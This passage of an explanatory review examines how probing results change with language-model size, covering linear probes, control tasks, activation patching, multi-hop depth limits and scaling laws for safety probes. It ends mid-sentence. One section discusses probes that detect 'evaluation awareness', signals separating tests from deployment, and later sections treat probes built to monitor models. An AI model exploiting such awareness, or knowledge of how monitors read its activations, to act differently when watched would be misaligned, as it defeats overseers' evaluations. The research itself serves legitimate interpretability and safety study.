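# Whether larger language models use extra capacity for stronger internal representations or for other computations

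## The question and how it can be measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually release a model in several sizes, and the versions with more parameters generally perform better. Researchers can record the numbers a model computes while making a prediction, called activations, and test what information the activations contain.

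These two kinds of evidence do not always improve together. Some properties of a text are easy to read from a small model's activations and about as easy to read from a larger model's, even though the larger model performs better. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports an example from experiments that tested whether activations carry the value that a prompt has attached to the item it asks about. Models with 160 and 410 million parameters ended near chance, while those with a billion or more all ended at an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.71. Other properties become easier to read as models grow. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) cites work on the Llama-2 family in which this happened for place and time between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Where a property does not become easier to read, something else has to account for the better performance. The question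 is what the extra capacity does, meaning the parameters a larger model has beyond those of a smaller one in the same family.

### Width, depth and the residual stream

A developer can add parameters to a language model by increasing its width or its depth. Width is the length of the hidden state, the list of numbers the model keeps for each token, and depth is the number of layers that update this list in turn. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a width of 768 and 12 layers. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a width of 4,096 and 32 layers for Llama-3.1-8B, and a width of 3,584 and 28 layers for Qwen2.5-7B, which is nearly as large. Most model families increase width and depth together, so comparing two sizes rarely isolates the effect of either.

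Each layer adds its output to the hidden state and leaves the old value in the sum. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the update in two parts, which combine to

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the hidden state that enters layer $l$. The term $a_l$ comes from attention, which moves information between tokens, and $m_l$ comes from the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token separately. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, a view associated with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A layer can remove information from the stream only by adding its opposite, so information that an early layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

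A feature is a property of the input, or of the coming output, that the model represents internally, though the field has no agreed definition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for a property of the input that most humans would recognise, such as "this text is in French". Often a feature corresponds to a direction in the hidden state, and the further the state lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A model can also hold more features than its hidden state has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, because a strong value on one feature alters the values read for features whose directions overlap with it.

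A linear probe is the simplest tool for finding such a direction. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether layer 6 of some model represents French. She runs a few thousand passages through the model, half of them French, and stores the hidden state $h$ at layer 6 for each. She then fits one weight per dimension, $w$, and a constant, $b$, so that the score $w \cdot h + b$ is high for French passages and low for the rest. Finally, she tests the probe on passages she didn't use to fit it. A common measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If a random French passage outscores a random non-French one 97 times in 100, the AUROC is 0.97 and the probe error, $1 - \text{AUROC}$, is 0.03.

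### Four places for the extra capacity

A larger model could use its added parameters for *stronger features*. It would then represent French, past tense, or the topic of a paragraph in the same way as the smaller model, but with less noise.

Extra parameters could go into *more features*, including facts. A wider hidden state has room for more directions, and larger layers can store more associations. The extra room may also help during training. In a small model, an update that improves one task can undo what the model has learned for another (gradient interference). Rare tasks would be the most likely to suffer.

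The third candidate is *longer chains* of computation, or new kinds of chains. Additional layers can build on what earlier layers computed, so the model reaches results that a shallower one could not.

Alternatively, a deeper model may do the same computation in smaller steps. Sixty layers would then do what thirty did, each changing the hidden state by about half as much. The effective depth, meaning the number of layers that build on earlier results, would grow more slowly than the total number of layers.

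These possibilities lead to different expectations for probes, for interventions (experiments that change an activation and observe the output) and for behaviour.

| Extra capacity goes into | Probes | Interventions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger features | Error falls for features that the small model already has | Changing such a feature shifts the output more reliably | Fewer slips on tasks that the small model can mostly do |
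| More features | Flat for common features; rare ones rise from chance | Changing a new feature affects only the inputs it belongs to | Gains on rare words, facts and tasks |
| Longer chains | Intermediate results become readable, in successive layers | Replacing an intermediate result changes the later results and the answer | Correct answers to questions with more dependent steps |
| Smaller steps | The same features appear at the same relative depth | Removing a single layer does little | Somewhat better predictions, with no rise in the number of steps |

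If a probe's result stays flat as models grow, that is evidence against stronger representations of the one feature it measures, but it is compatible with the other three rows. A model can also use extra capacity in more than one way. Gurnee and colleagues probed for over 100 features in seven models of the Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found several patterns. Parts of speech and compound words looked much the same at every size. Many facts about people had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models. Other features seemed to split. A small model may have one neuron for text in capitals, while a large one can have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in program code and shouting. A researcher who probes for the coarse feature in the large model will then find it spread over several neurons and may mistake it for a weaker feature.

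### Why more layers should allow longer chains

Of the four possible uses of extra capacity, longer chains of computation have the clearest theoretical support. To produce one token, a model runs its input through all its layers once, from first to last, in what is called a forward pass. If a result first appears at layer 20, only later layers can use it in that pass.

Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* includes this question: what is the state flower of the US state that was Nth to join the union, where N is the age at which Alexander Pushkin died? Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and Nebraska's flower is the goldenrod. Each lookup, or hop, needs the result of the one before. If the model retrieves the 37 at layer 20 but its knowledge of the order of the states is stored in layer 15, the second lookup fails, even though the model has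 both facts. A model that is allowed to write out its reasoning before the answer, a chain of thought, avoids this problem because it can write "37", and that token enters at the first layer on the next pass.

Llama-2 models have shown something like this failure. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, reports that they reliably recalled the intermediate entity of a two-hop question but often failed to apply it to the second hop. Adding a mechanism that let lower layers reuse information from higher ones raised accuracy substantially, according to the survey. It also describes layer depth as the primary bottleneck for reasoning without written steps.

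The cleanest test comes from Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on facts about 250 invented people linked by 10 relations, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The test questions chained two, three or four relations in combinations that were not in the training data. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers varied only the number of layers and used an amount of training data that had been enough for a 12-layer model. Guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

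| Layers | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

The need for layers rises with the number of hops. (The odd 25% in the top row may have to do with the data: the four-hop models trained on four times as many questions as the three-hop ones.)

The same researchers also derived a lower bound. In "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" the relations come before the name, and a token in such a model can draw only on the tokens before it. So the model processes the relations without knowing whom the question concerns, and whatever the last few tokens learn about them arrives through attention. With $L$ layers, width $d$, $H$ attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) and $p$ bits per number, that channel carries at most $4LpdH$ bits. A chain of $k$ relations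 can amount to at least $(3/2)^k$ different functions from person to person, if one chooses the relations to make the task hard, and telling these apart takes more than $k/2$ bits. Hence

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

The derivation assumes that the person named does not affect which tokens the model attends to, and nobody has shown whether the result holds without that assumption. The inequality is also very weak at realistic model sizes. For the smallest GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, it requires a second layer only when a question has more than about 1.2 million hops. It shows that the required depth grows in proportion to the number of hops when width is fixed, and that width can partly substitute for depth, but it does not explain why the two-layer models failed at two hops.

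Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, dropped the assumption about attention by studying a harder task, in which every function in the chain takes a second input. They proved that for any fixed $L$ there is a task with $L$ dependent steps that a model with $L+1$ layers can do while remaining very small, but that a model with $L$ layers can do only if its size grows as a power of the prompt length $n$. The exact condition for failure is $Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$, where $d$ is here the width of a single head. For two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, the right-hand side is about 1.06, and $Hdp$ is larger than that in every real model. Both theorems describe how requirements grow and don't give a limit for a model in use.

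One layer per step is too strict a rule. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), each added layer roughly doubled the number of hops that a trained model could follow. The likely reason is a shortcut that combines neighbouring hops into one longer jump, then pairs of jumps into longer ones, so that eight hops take three rounds of combining. To use this shortcut on the Pushkin question, the model would have to work out "flower of the state with number such-and-such" before knowing the number. That amounts to holding a table of fifty flowers ready, which again uses width in place of depth.

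A model with enough layers for a task may not learn to use them in training. Yao and colleagues' 12-layer model answered 4.3% of four-hop questions when trained on as much data as the two-hop task needed. It needed twenty times as much data to master them, as did GPT-2 architectures of up to 770 million parameters. In a bigger invented world the factor was a hundred, but it fell to five, with no added layers, when the researchers taught two-hop questions first, then three-hop, then four-hop. The depth argument therefore shows what a larger model could do, but experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary training on ordinary text produces the longer chains.

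### What a probe leaves undecided

Much of the evidence about model size comes from probes because they take little compute and work on any model whose activations researchers can inspect. Probes have two weaknesses that matter when comparing models of different sizes.

The first concerns fitting. A linear probe has one weight for each dimension of its input, so a probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, while one on the smallest GPT-2 has 768. With $d$ weights and a constant, a linear probe can reproduce any labelling of $d+1$ examples in general position. Testing on unseen examples detects plain memorisation, but not a probe that has learned a cruder rule that also works on those examples, such as that "table" is usually a noun.

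Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. Their main task was to tag each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can do well only by recognising words and memorising their tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer did about as well on the real tags, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 4.5 points.

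Their comparison of two ELMo layers is closer to the question of size. The first layer had slightly higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer made individual words easier to recognise, which probably explains its small lead in accuracy. Similarly, a probe could score equally well on a small and a large model while relying on different information in each.

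Researchers still use the method and now often report selectivity in AUROC. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state taken from written reasoning will help when inserted elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and the real probes beat these by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B.

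*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a fair objection to control tasks. The method attributes all success on random tags to the probe, although part of it comes from the representation, because the tags depend on the word and the hidden state contains the word. The paper's own technique, which tunes a prompt instead of training a classifier, scored 74.48% on random tags and so looked unselective, although a separate test had suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is best taken as a warning that the probe's accuracy has more than one explanation.

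The other weakness is that a probe detects information whether or not the model uses it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe with perfect accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text. Interventions along what the paper calls the vision-language axis had their largest effect at layer 5, but this probe's scores could not have identified that layer because they were the same at every layer.

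The direction a probe finds can also mislead. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained for the purpose, to split the direction of a probe for true and false statements into finer features. Switching off the features that best matched the probe's direction seldom changed the model's behaviour. Selecting features by how active they were, as well as by how closely they matched, changed it in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, two very different sets of directions sorted a model's failures on medical questions equally well, at 51.2% and 51.5%.

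To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change it. Yao and colleagues did so with activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from a run on a different prompt. For each four-hop question, they picked a second question that differed in only one intermediate person, such as the one at the second hop. They ran both, copied the last token's hidden state at one layer from the second run into the first, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Averaged over 3,000 questions, changing the first person mattered most at layer 1 and changing the second at layers 2 and 3, with the third and fourth following in deeper layers. A probe had already found all four people in that token's hidden state, and patching showed that the answer depended on them and in what order the model used them. The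 model was small and trained only on such questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines whether large models keep to the same order.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) cites work questioning how effective, faithful and selective interventions are, since an edit aimed at one feature can disturb others. The effects of interventions are also hard to compare across model sizes. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off a single neuron that responded to French, the loss (the model's prediction error) on French text rose by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The small model has about 12,000 neurons in total, and the large one has about 524,000. The large model may use this neuron less, or many other neurons may carry the same information, and removing one neuron at a time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

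## Probes that read the same in small and large models

A small model seems to represent personality concepts about as well as a larger one. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, used the Big Five Inventory-2, a standard questionnaire of 60 short statements. Each statement belongs to one of five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality or open-mindedness. They put each statement into a prompt that listed the five traits and asked for the matching one. At every layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the trait from the hidden state of the last token. With so few statements, they trained on 59, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every statement. Random guessing would be right about one time in five.

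In every model, probe accuracy rose steeply over the early layers, was high by about 20% of the depth, and stayed high to the end. Harada and Hamada found very similar curves when they compared a smaller and a larger model in each of three families: Gemma (2 and 7 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (3 and 7 billion) and Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion). Their explanation is that recognising a trait takes common vocabulary, evaluative words and familiar contexts, which small models learn well. They contrast traits with geographic coordinates, which depend on facts about particular places and become easier to read in larger models.

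The explanation is plausible and fits the questionnaire's design. The 60 statements cover 15 narrower facets, about four statements each, so a probe tested on one statement has usually trained on several that describe nearly the same behaviour. Shared words may be enough for the probe to classify the statement correctly. Grammar is a useful comparison because individual words are a much weaker clue to whether a sentence is grammatical. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) probed 25 models on the 67 datasets of BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that use nearly the same words but differ in whether they are grammatical. Probes succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets in Pythia-14m and on 94.0% in Qwen3-14B, and model size was the best predictor of the success rate.

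The grammar study covers a thousandfold range of model sizes, while the largest size ratio within a pair in the personality study is 3.5. The personality study also uses only sixty statements. At an accuracy of 80%, chance alone shifts the result by about five points in either direction, so a gap of ten points between two models could go unnoticed. The pairs hardly test depth, so the flat result is mainly about width, over a small range. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, fewer than the 36 of Qwen2.5-3B, and the two Llama models have 28 and 32.

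Harada and Hamada also tested whether the 8-billion-parameter Llama uses this information. They found the neurons most selective for each trait and forced them to extreme values. At layer 16, this moved the probe's reading to the targeted trait in up to about 80% of trials. The model's answer changed to the targeted trait in about half of trials at best, and only when the researchers changed neurons throughout the model. Changing layer 16 alone had almost no effect on the answer. If larger models represented traits more strongly, such interventions should shift their answers more reliably, but the study has no comparison with a smaller model.

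### A threshold, then a plateau

The in-context binding experiments in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* cover a wider range of sizes and rule out the vocabulary explanation. Each prompt lists several pairs, such as "lock: balance" and "mutex: queue", followed by distracting text and a question about one item, such as "The task for mutex is:". Every trial draws new pairs, so the word "mutex" doesn't predict its partner, and a model has to track which words are paired in the prompt to answer. With six pairs, a probe that detected only which partners were in the prompt would be right one time in six (an accuracy of 0.167).

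The study probed a fixed middle layer in copies of the Pythia models that their developers had saved at many points in training. Accuracy rose over training in the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters (the rank correlation between accuracy and training step was between 0.89 and 1.00). The two smaller models showed no significant trend and ended close to the one-in-six baseline. The three larger models all finished with accuracies between 0.65 and 0.71, although the largest has nearly seven times as many parameters as the smallest of the three.

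So there is a threshold somewhere between 410 million and a billion parameters, and little change above it. The paper doesn't explain the threshold, but extra depth cannot be the reason. The feature appears in Pythia-1B, which is wider than Pythia-410M (2,048 versus 1,024) but has fewer layers (16 versus 24).

The evidence for the plateau is weaker than the evidence for the threshold. The researchers repeated the measurement on Pythia-1.4B with separate code and chose the layer using held-out data. Accuracy then reached 0.972, and Pythia-410M again showed no significant rise. Both measurements support the threshold, but their accuracies for Pythia-1.4B differ widely. The choice of layer alone can make a large difference. In Pythia-1.4B, the best layer beat the final one by 0.317. A fixed middle layer may suit one model size better than another, so similar results at that layer don't establish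 that the three models represent the pairs equally well.

The larger model also performed about as well as the smaller one, so there is little improvement for the extra capacity to explain. In the paper's steering trials, the unmodified 1.4-billion-parameter model named the right partner 32.3% of the time, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model 32.1%. A larger model that answered much better while its probe results stayed the same would give stronger evidence about how the extra capacity is used.

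The study also includes three sizes of OLMo-2, a family from the Allen Institute for AI. The release omits the code that produced these probe results across training, so outsiders cannot check the results or how the researchers chose the layer and built the trials. The reported figures don't show the same plateau. The models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters ended at 2.33, 1.20 and 1.58 times the baseline, all far below 0.65. The range of 0.65 to 0.71 therefore seems to apply to Pythia alone. The evidence is especially thin for the 7-billion-parameter model, which has six checkpoints that stop after 34 billion tokens of training.

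### The layer where a probe works best

A feature can be equally easy to read in two models but appear at different depths. Manek (2026) reports a large change of this kind for evaluation awareness in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. Evaluation awareness here means information in the activations that distinguishes a test from deployment.

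Manek built a direction for each layer from 203 pairs of synthetic prompts. Each prompt ends with an answer, such as the letter A or B, that labels it as evaluation or deployment. The direction is the difference between the average hidden states at that answer token:

$$v_l = \bar{h}_l^{\,\text{eval}} - \bar{h}_l^{\,\text{deploy}}$$

To score a new text, Manek projected each token's hidden state onto $v_l$ and averaged the results. The test set had 400 items from the Situational Awareness Dataset, 200 of each kind. Manek also asked every model directly which kind each item was.

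| Model | Peak AUROC | Depth of the peak | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 33% | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 96% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 97% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 56% | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 2.1% | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 3.1% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 97.6% | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 30.4% | 50.7% |
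| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 37.5% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 43% | 51.5% |

The signal does not get stronger with size. In Qwen it rises, drops at 7 billion parameters and then partly recovers, while in Gemma it falls throughout. As Qwen models grow, the peak moves from the last layers to the first few, except in the smallest model. In Gemma it moves from late layers to about a third of the way through. Both Llama models peak in the middle. Manek tentatively suggests that small models rely on local cues that become separable only after much processing, while large models represent the whole context more abstractly and earlier.

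The Qwen results are hard to reconcile with that suggestion. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so a depth of 2.1% is layer 1, and Manek reads each layer's input before its attention has run. If the numbering is as the paper describes, the hidden state at that point is only the token's embedding, a fixed list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and no information has moved between tokens. A text's score is then an average of fixed values, one per token, which amounts to a weighted word count. The direction comes from the embeddings of the answer letters and cannot depend on the prompts before them. An AUROC of 0.754 under these conditions means that the two halves of the test set use different words, and is no evidence that the larger model identifies the context at an earlier layer. The 32-billion-parameter model peaks at layer 2 of 64, when only one layer has run.

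Other probes for evaluation awareness also respond to surface cues. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. When she rewrote user requests in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, the probe classed 94.5% of them as evaluation, but it classed none of the conversational test items that way. Training on all four combinations of format and purpose cut the error on rewritten requests to 7.2%, so the activations can support a better distinction, but a probe trained on the usual data can rely on format instead. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) reports that surface properties such as language and tense were already easy to read in early layers of Llama-3.1, while truth was easiest to read in the middle layers. That pattern suggests that a peak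 in the very first layers reflects wording.

### Correct and incorrect answers

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested whether linear probes could tell correct answers from incorrect ones in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Each model read a question with a correct or an incorrect answer, and the probe classified the answer from the hidden state at the last token. No question appeared in both the training and the test data. Answer length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

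The probe scored 0.80 in the smallest GPT-2, 0.84 in the next two sizes, and 0.91 to 0.97 in the eight newer models. Among the newer models, the score does not rise steadily with size. Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.93, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.92, and Llama-3.2-3B scored highest.

The geometry of the feature also changes little. Cho and colleagues projected the hidden states onto a few dimensions chosen to separate the two classes. They then compared each projected state $x$ with the average correct state $\mu_c$ and the average incorrect state $\mu_i$:

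$$\text{conf}(x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert}}{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert} + e^{-\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert}}$$

A value above one half means the answer lies closer to the correct average. This rule came within 0.02 AUROC of the trained probe. In every model it worked best with two to eight dimensions, including three in the smallest GPT-2 and two in Qwen2.5-14B. Adding more made it worse. In five models from GPT-2 to Qwen2-7B, the researchers swapped part of the hidden state between correct and incorrect examples, and swapping one to five dimensions gave the best results. Larger models have far more dimensions, but they don't appear to use more of them for this distinction.

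Cho and colleagues trained a probe on several question sets and tested it on one it had not seen. The AUROC on unseen sets rose more with model size than the AUROC within TruthfulQA. From Qwen2-1.5B to Qwen2-7B, the AUROC on unseen sets rose from 0.848 to 0.905, and the AUROC within TruthfulQA rose from 0.877 to 0.901. From the 1-billion to the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, the AUROC on unseen sets rose from 0.729 to 0.799, and the AUROC within TruthfulQA rose from 0.924 to 0.970. A larger model may represent correctness in a way that holds across more kinds of question, which a probe trained and tested on one dataset would mostly fail to detect. The evidence for this is slight because it comes from only two pairs of models.

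Cho and colleagues report that the best layer moves earlier as models grow, but there is no consistent movement within model families. The best layer is the last one in all three sizes of GPT-2, from 124 to 774 million parameters. In the newer models it lies between 46% and 75% of the depth, moving later with size in Qwen2 (from 61% to 75%) and earlier in Llama-3.2 (from 56% to 46%). The overall shift is therefore between GPT-2 and the newer models. All the models below a billion parameters are GPT-2 models without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), and all the others have had it, a confound the researchers acknowledge when they discuss transfer between datasets. Size, instruction tuning or any other difference between GPT-2, released in 2019, and its successors could explain the shift.

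### Why the best layer is a poor guide

In other studies, the best layer stays at about the same relative depth as models grow, or moves the other way. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, it was between 64% and 80% of the way through the model in all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from layer 16 of 24 in the smallest to layer 64 of 80 in the largest. In the 14-billion-parameter model it was layer 31 of 48, where Manek found layer 1. Differences between the datasets probably explain much of the disagreement. The safety probes had to separate pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label, and their first-layer results were near chance. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 probe evaluations on vision and language models. In the language models, the best depth was between 50% and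 70% and varied little with size.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) looked for signs of hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. Here the best layer moved later with size, from 9% of the depth in the smallest GPT-2 to 59% in the largest and 85% in Qwen2.5-7B. The results are uneven, with the best layer at 25% in Pythia-6.9B and at the embedding layer in Pythia-410M, which the paper says may be an error in extracting the activations. The smallest GPT-2 has its best layer near the start in this study but at the very end in the work of Cho and colleagues, although both studies test roughly whether a statement is right.

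Part of the problem is that the best layer is the position of a maximum, and small errors can move that position a long way when the curve is nearly flat. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the AUROC on PopQA, a set of factual questions, stayed within 0.01 of its maximum from three-eighths of the depth onwards in a Llama and a Qwen model. In a slightly different sample, almost any layer in the last 60% could have been the best. The problem is worse when the curve has two peaks. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that performance on several kinds of semantic task rises, dips in an intermediate region and recovers near the top. If the early peak rises slightly above the late one in a larger model, the best layer shifts by half the network, even though both peaks have hardly changed.

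This problem could also affect Manek's test. With 200 items of each kind, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024, and each peak is the highest AUROC among 16 or more layers measured on the same items. A lead of 0.01 or 0.02 is too small to show where the signal is strongest.

### Whether an earlier feature frees later layers

A larger model could finish with a feature sooner and use its remaining layers for other work only if the feature became available earlier. A better measure of this than the peak would be the first layer at which a probe comes close to its maximum, on the same data and within one model family. It would also help to report depth in layers as well as percentages. The best layer for reading correctness is the 12th in the smallest GPT-2, the 17th in Llama-3.1-8B and the 33rd in Qwen2.5-14B. The peak therefore comes after more layers in the larger models, and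 15 layers follow it in both of them, compared with none in GPT-2. The personality curves show no earlier arrival, since they level off at about the same relative depth in the smaller and larger models.

The model would also have to use the feature at the early position. Cho and colleagues come closest to showing this. When they pushed the hidden state along the correctness direction at layer 20 of Qwen2-7B, the share of wrong answers varied between 52% and 61%, depending on the direction and strength of the push. Random directions changed it by less than a percentage point. But they steered only at the best layer, and all six models they steered were instruction-tuned and from the newer families, so there is no GPT-2 result to compare. Manek ran no interventions and notes that activation patching would be needed. The answers models gave when asked can't replace such a test, because as the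 peak moved earlier, they became more accurate in Qwen and less accurate in Gemma.

Later layers would then have to stop working on the feature, and the personality study provides some evidence against this. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the probe stopped improving at around layer 6 of 32, but the neurons most selective for each trait were concentrated in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19. So the model keeps computing with a trait well after a probe can read it, and readability alone doesn't show that later layers are free for other computations.

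Finally, the later layers would have to do something that the smaller model does not, and do it because the feature arrived early. One could test this by removing the feature from the large model's early layers and restoring it at the relative depth where it appears in the small one. If early arrival matters, the delay should hurt tasks that build on the feature but not unrelated tasks. Neither Manek nor Cho and colleagues ran such an experiment or identified a computation in the later layers of a large model that smaller models in the same family lack.

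## Probe error that falls as models grow

Some probe results may be flat across model sizes mainly because the dataset is too easy. If a probe on a small model already has an AUROC near 1, a probe on a larger model has almost no room to do better. Wu and Wei built six harder datasets for *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* and probed 20 models from five families on them. Probe error (1 minus AUROC) fell with model size on every dataset and in every family.

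### Why public datasets could not show a trend

Wu and Wei also probed 26 public safety datasets. On the 14 where they could score it, a simple classifier that uses only the words and two-word phrases in a text, with no language model, had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. When individual words reveal the label, a small model's activations are enough, because they contain the words. On 7 of these 14 datasets, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.90 or more after training on just 32 labelled examples. Some of the harder public datasets ran out of labels while the probe was still improving. None of the 14 had enough labels to train on more than 31,623 examples.

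Their own datasets consist of minimal pairs, two texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. For the truth task, they took facts from Wikidata, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", and paired each with a false version whose answer is true of somebody else, here "United States Marine Corps". The test statements use relations, such as who is married to whom, that don't occur in the training statements, so a probe cannot succeed by learning the usual answers for each relation. A few cues remain, such as in statements about given names, where the spelling often reveals the answer ("The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi"). A classifier that read single statements reached an AUROC of 0.85 on that relation.

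The researchers used base models, without instruction tuning, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained two kinds of linear probe on each model, using ten different numbers of labels from 32 to a million. The last-token probe reads one layer at the end of the prompt. The CC++ probe reads every layer at every token and takes the highest smoothed score in the text. On Qwen2.5-7B, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the CC++ probe has 100,352.

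### The size law

With a million labels, the error of CC++ on the truth task fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the largest. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, the seven sizes lie close to a straight line, which means that the error follows a power law:

$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. Wu and Wei estimated $A = 0.15$, the error at one billion parameters, and $\alpha = 0.22$, which sets how fast the error falls. Each doubling in size multiplies the error by $2^{-0.22}$, or about 0.86. No model is more than 0.012 from the line.

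A trend like this is easy to miss. For 7 and 14 billion parameters, the law gives

$$0.15 \times 7^{-0.22} \approx 0.098 \qquad 0.15 \times 14^{-0.22} \approx 0.084$$

so the AUROC rises from 0.902 to 0.916. On a chart that runs from 0.5 to 1 this looks flat, although the probe now puts 14% fewer pairs of examples in the wrong order. The same 14% is worth 0.025 of AUROC between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, but only 0.010 between 36 and 72 billion. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so equal proportional improvements look smaller and smaller as the probe gets better. The researchers found hardly any sign of a real limit. When they added a constant to the law for error that no increase in size would remove, the best estimate was zero on five tasks and at most 0.002 on the sixth.

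The trend also shows up reliably only across a wide range of sizes. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes, $\alpha$ ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, where a negative value means the error rose. Fits to three neighbouring sizes gave 0.10 to 0.28. The estimate settled only when the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest. They also used the three smallest models to predict the error of the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models, over several tasks and both probes. The law's predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 68% of cases, compared with 23% when assuming no change from the 3-billion-parameter model.

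### The label law

The size law describes the error a probe reaches with plenty of labels. With very few, every probe is at chance, an error of 0.5. To describe what happens in between, Wu and Wei started from the floor $E(N)$ and added the part of the distance to it that the probe has yet to cover:

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\frac{D_0}{D + D_0}$$

$D$ is the number of labels, and $D_0$ is the number at which the probe is halfway from chance to the floor. The fraction falls from 1 with no labels to nearly 0 with very many. They chose this curve because it fitted best among four curves that each have a single constant, and it doesn't rest on a theory of how models represent truth.

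Fitted separately to each Qwen2.5 model, $D_0$ fell from about 8,200 labels in the smallest to 240 in the largest. On logarithmic scales the slope was −0.51, close to −1/2, so the researchers replaced the seven values with $D_0 = B/\sqrt{N}$ and a single constant, $B = 3{,}400$:

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

The number of labels needed to get halfway falls roughly with the square root of model size, so a model four times as large needs about half as many. When fitted separately for each model family, the exponent ranged from 0.11 in Ministral-3 to 0.64 in Qwen3.5. The formula for the last-token probe also needs one more constant because that probe's error falls more gradually as labels are added.

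The number of labels has a large effect on how much model size seems to matter. These are the AUROCs that the two laws give for the truth task on Qwen2.5:

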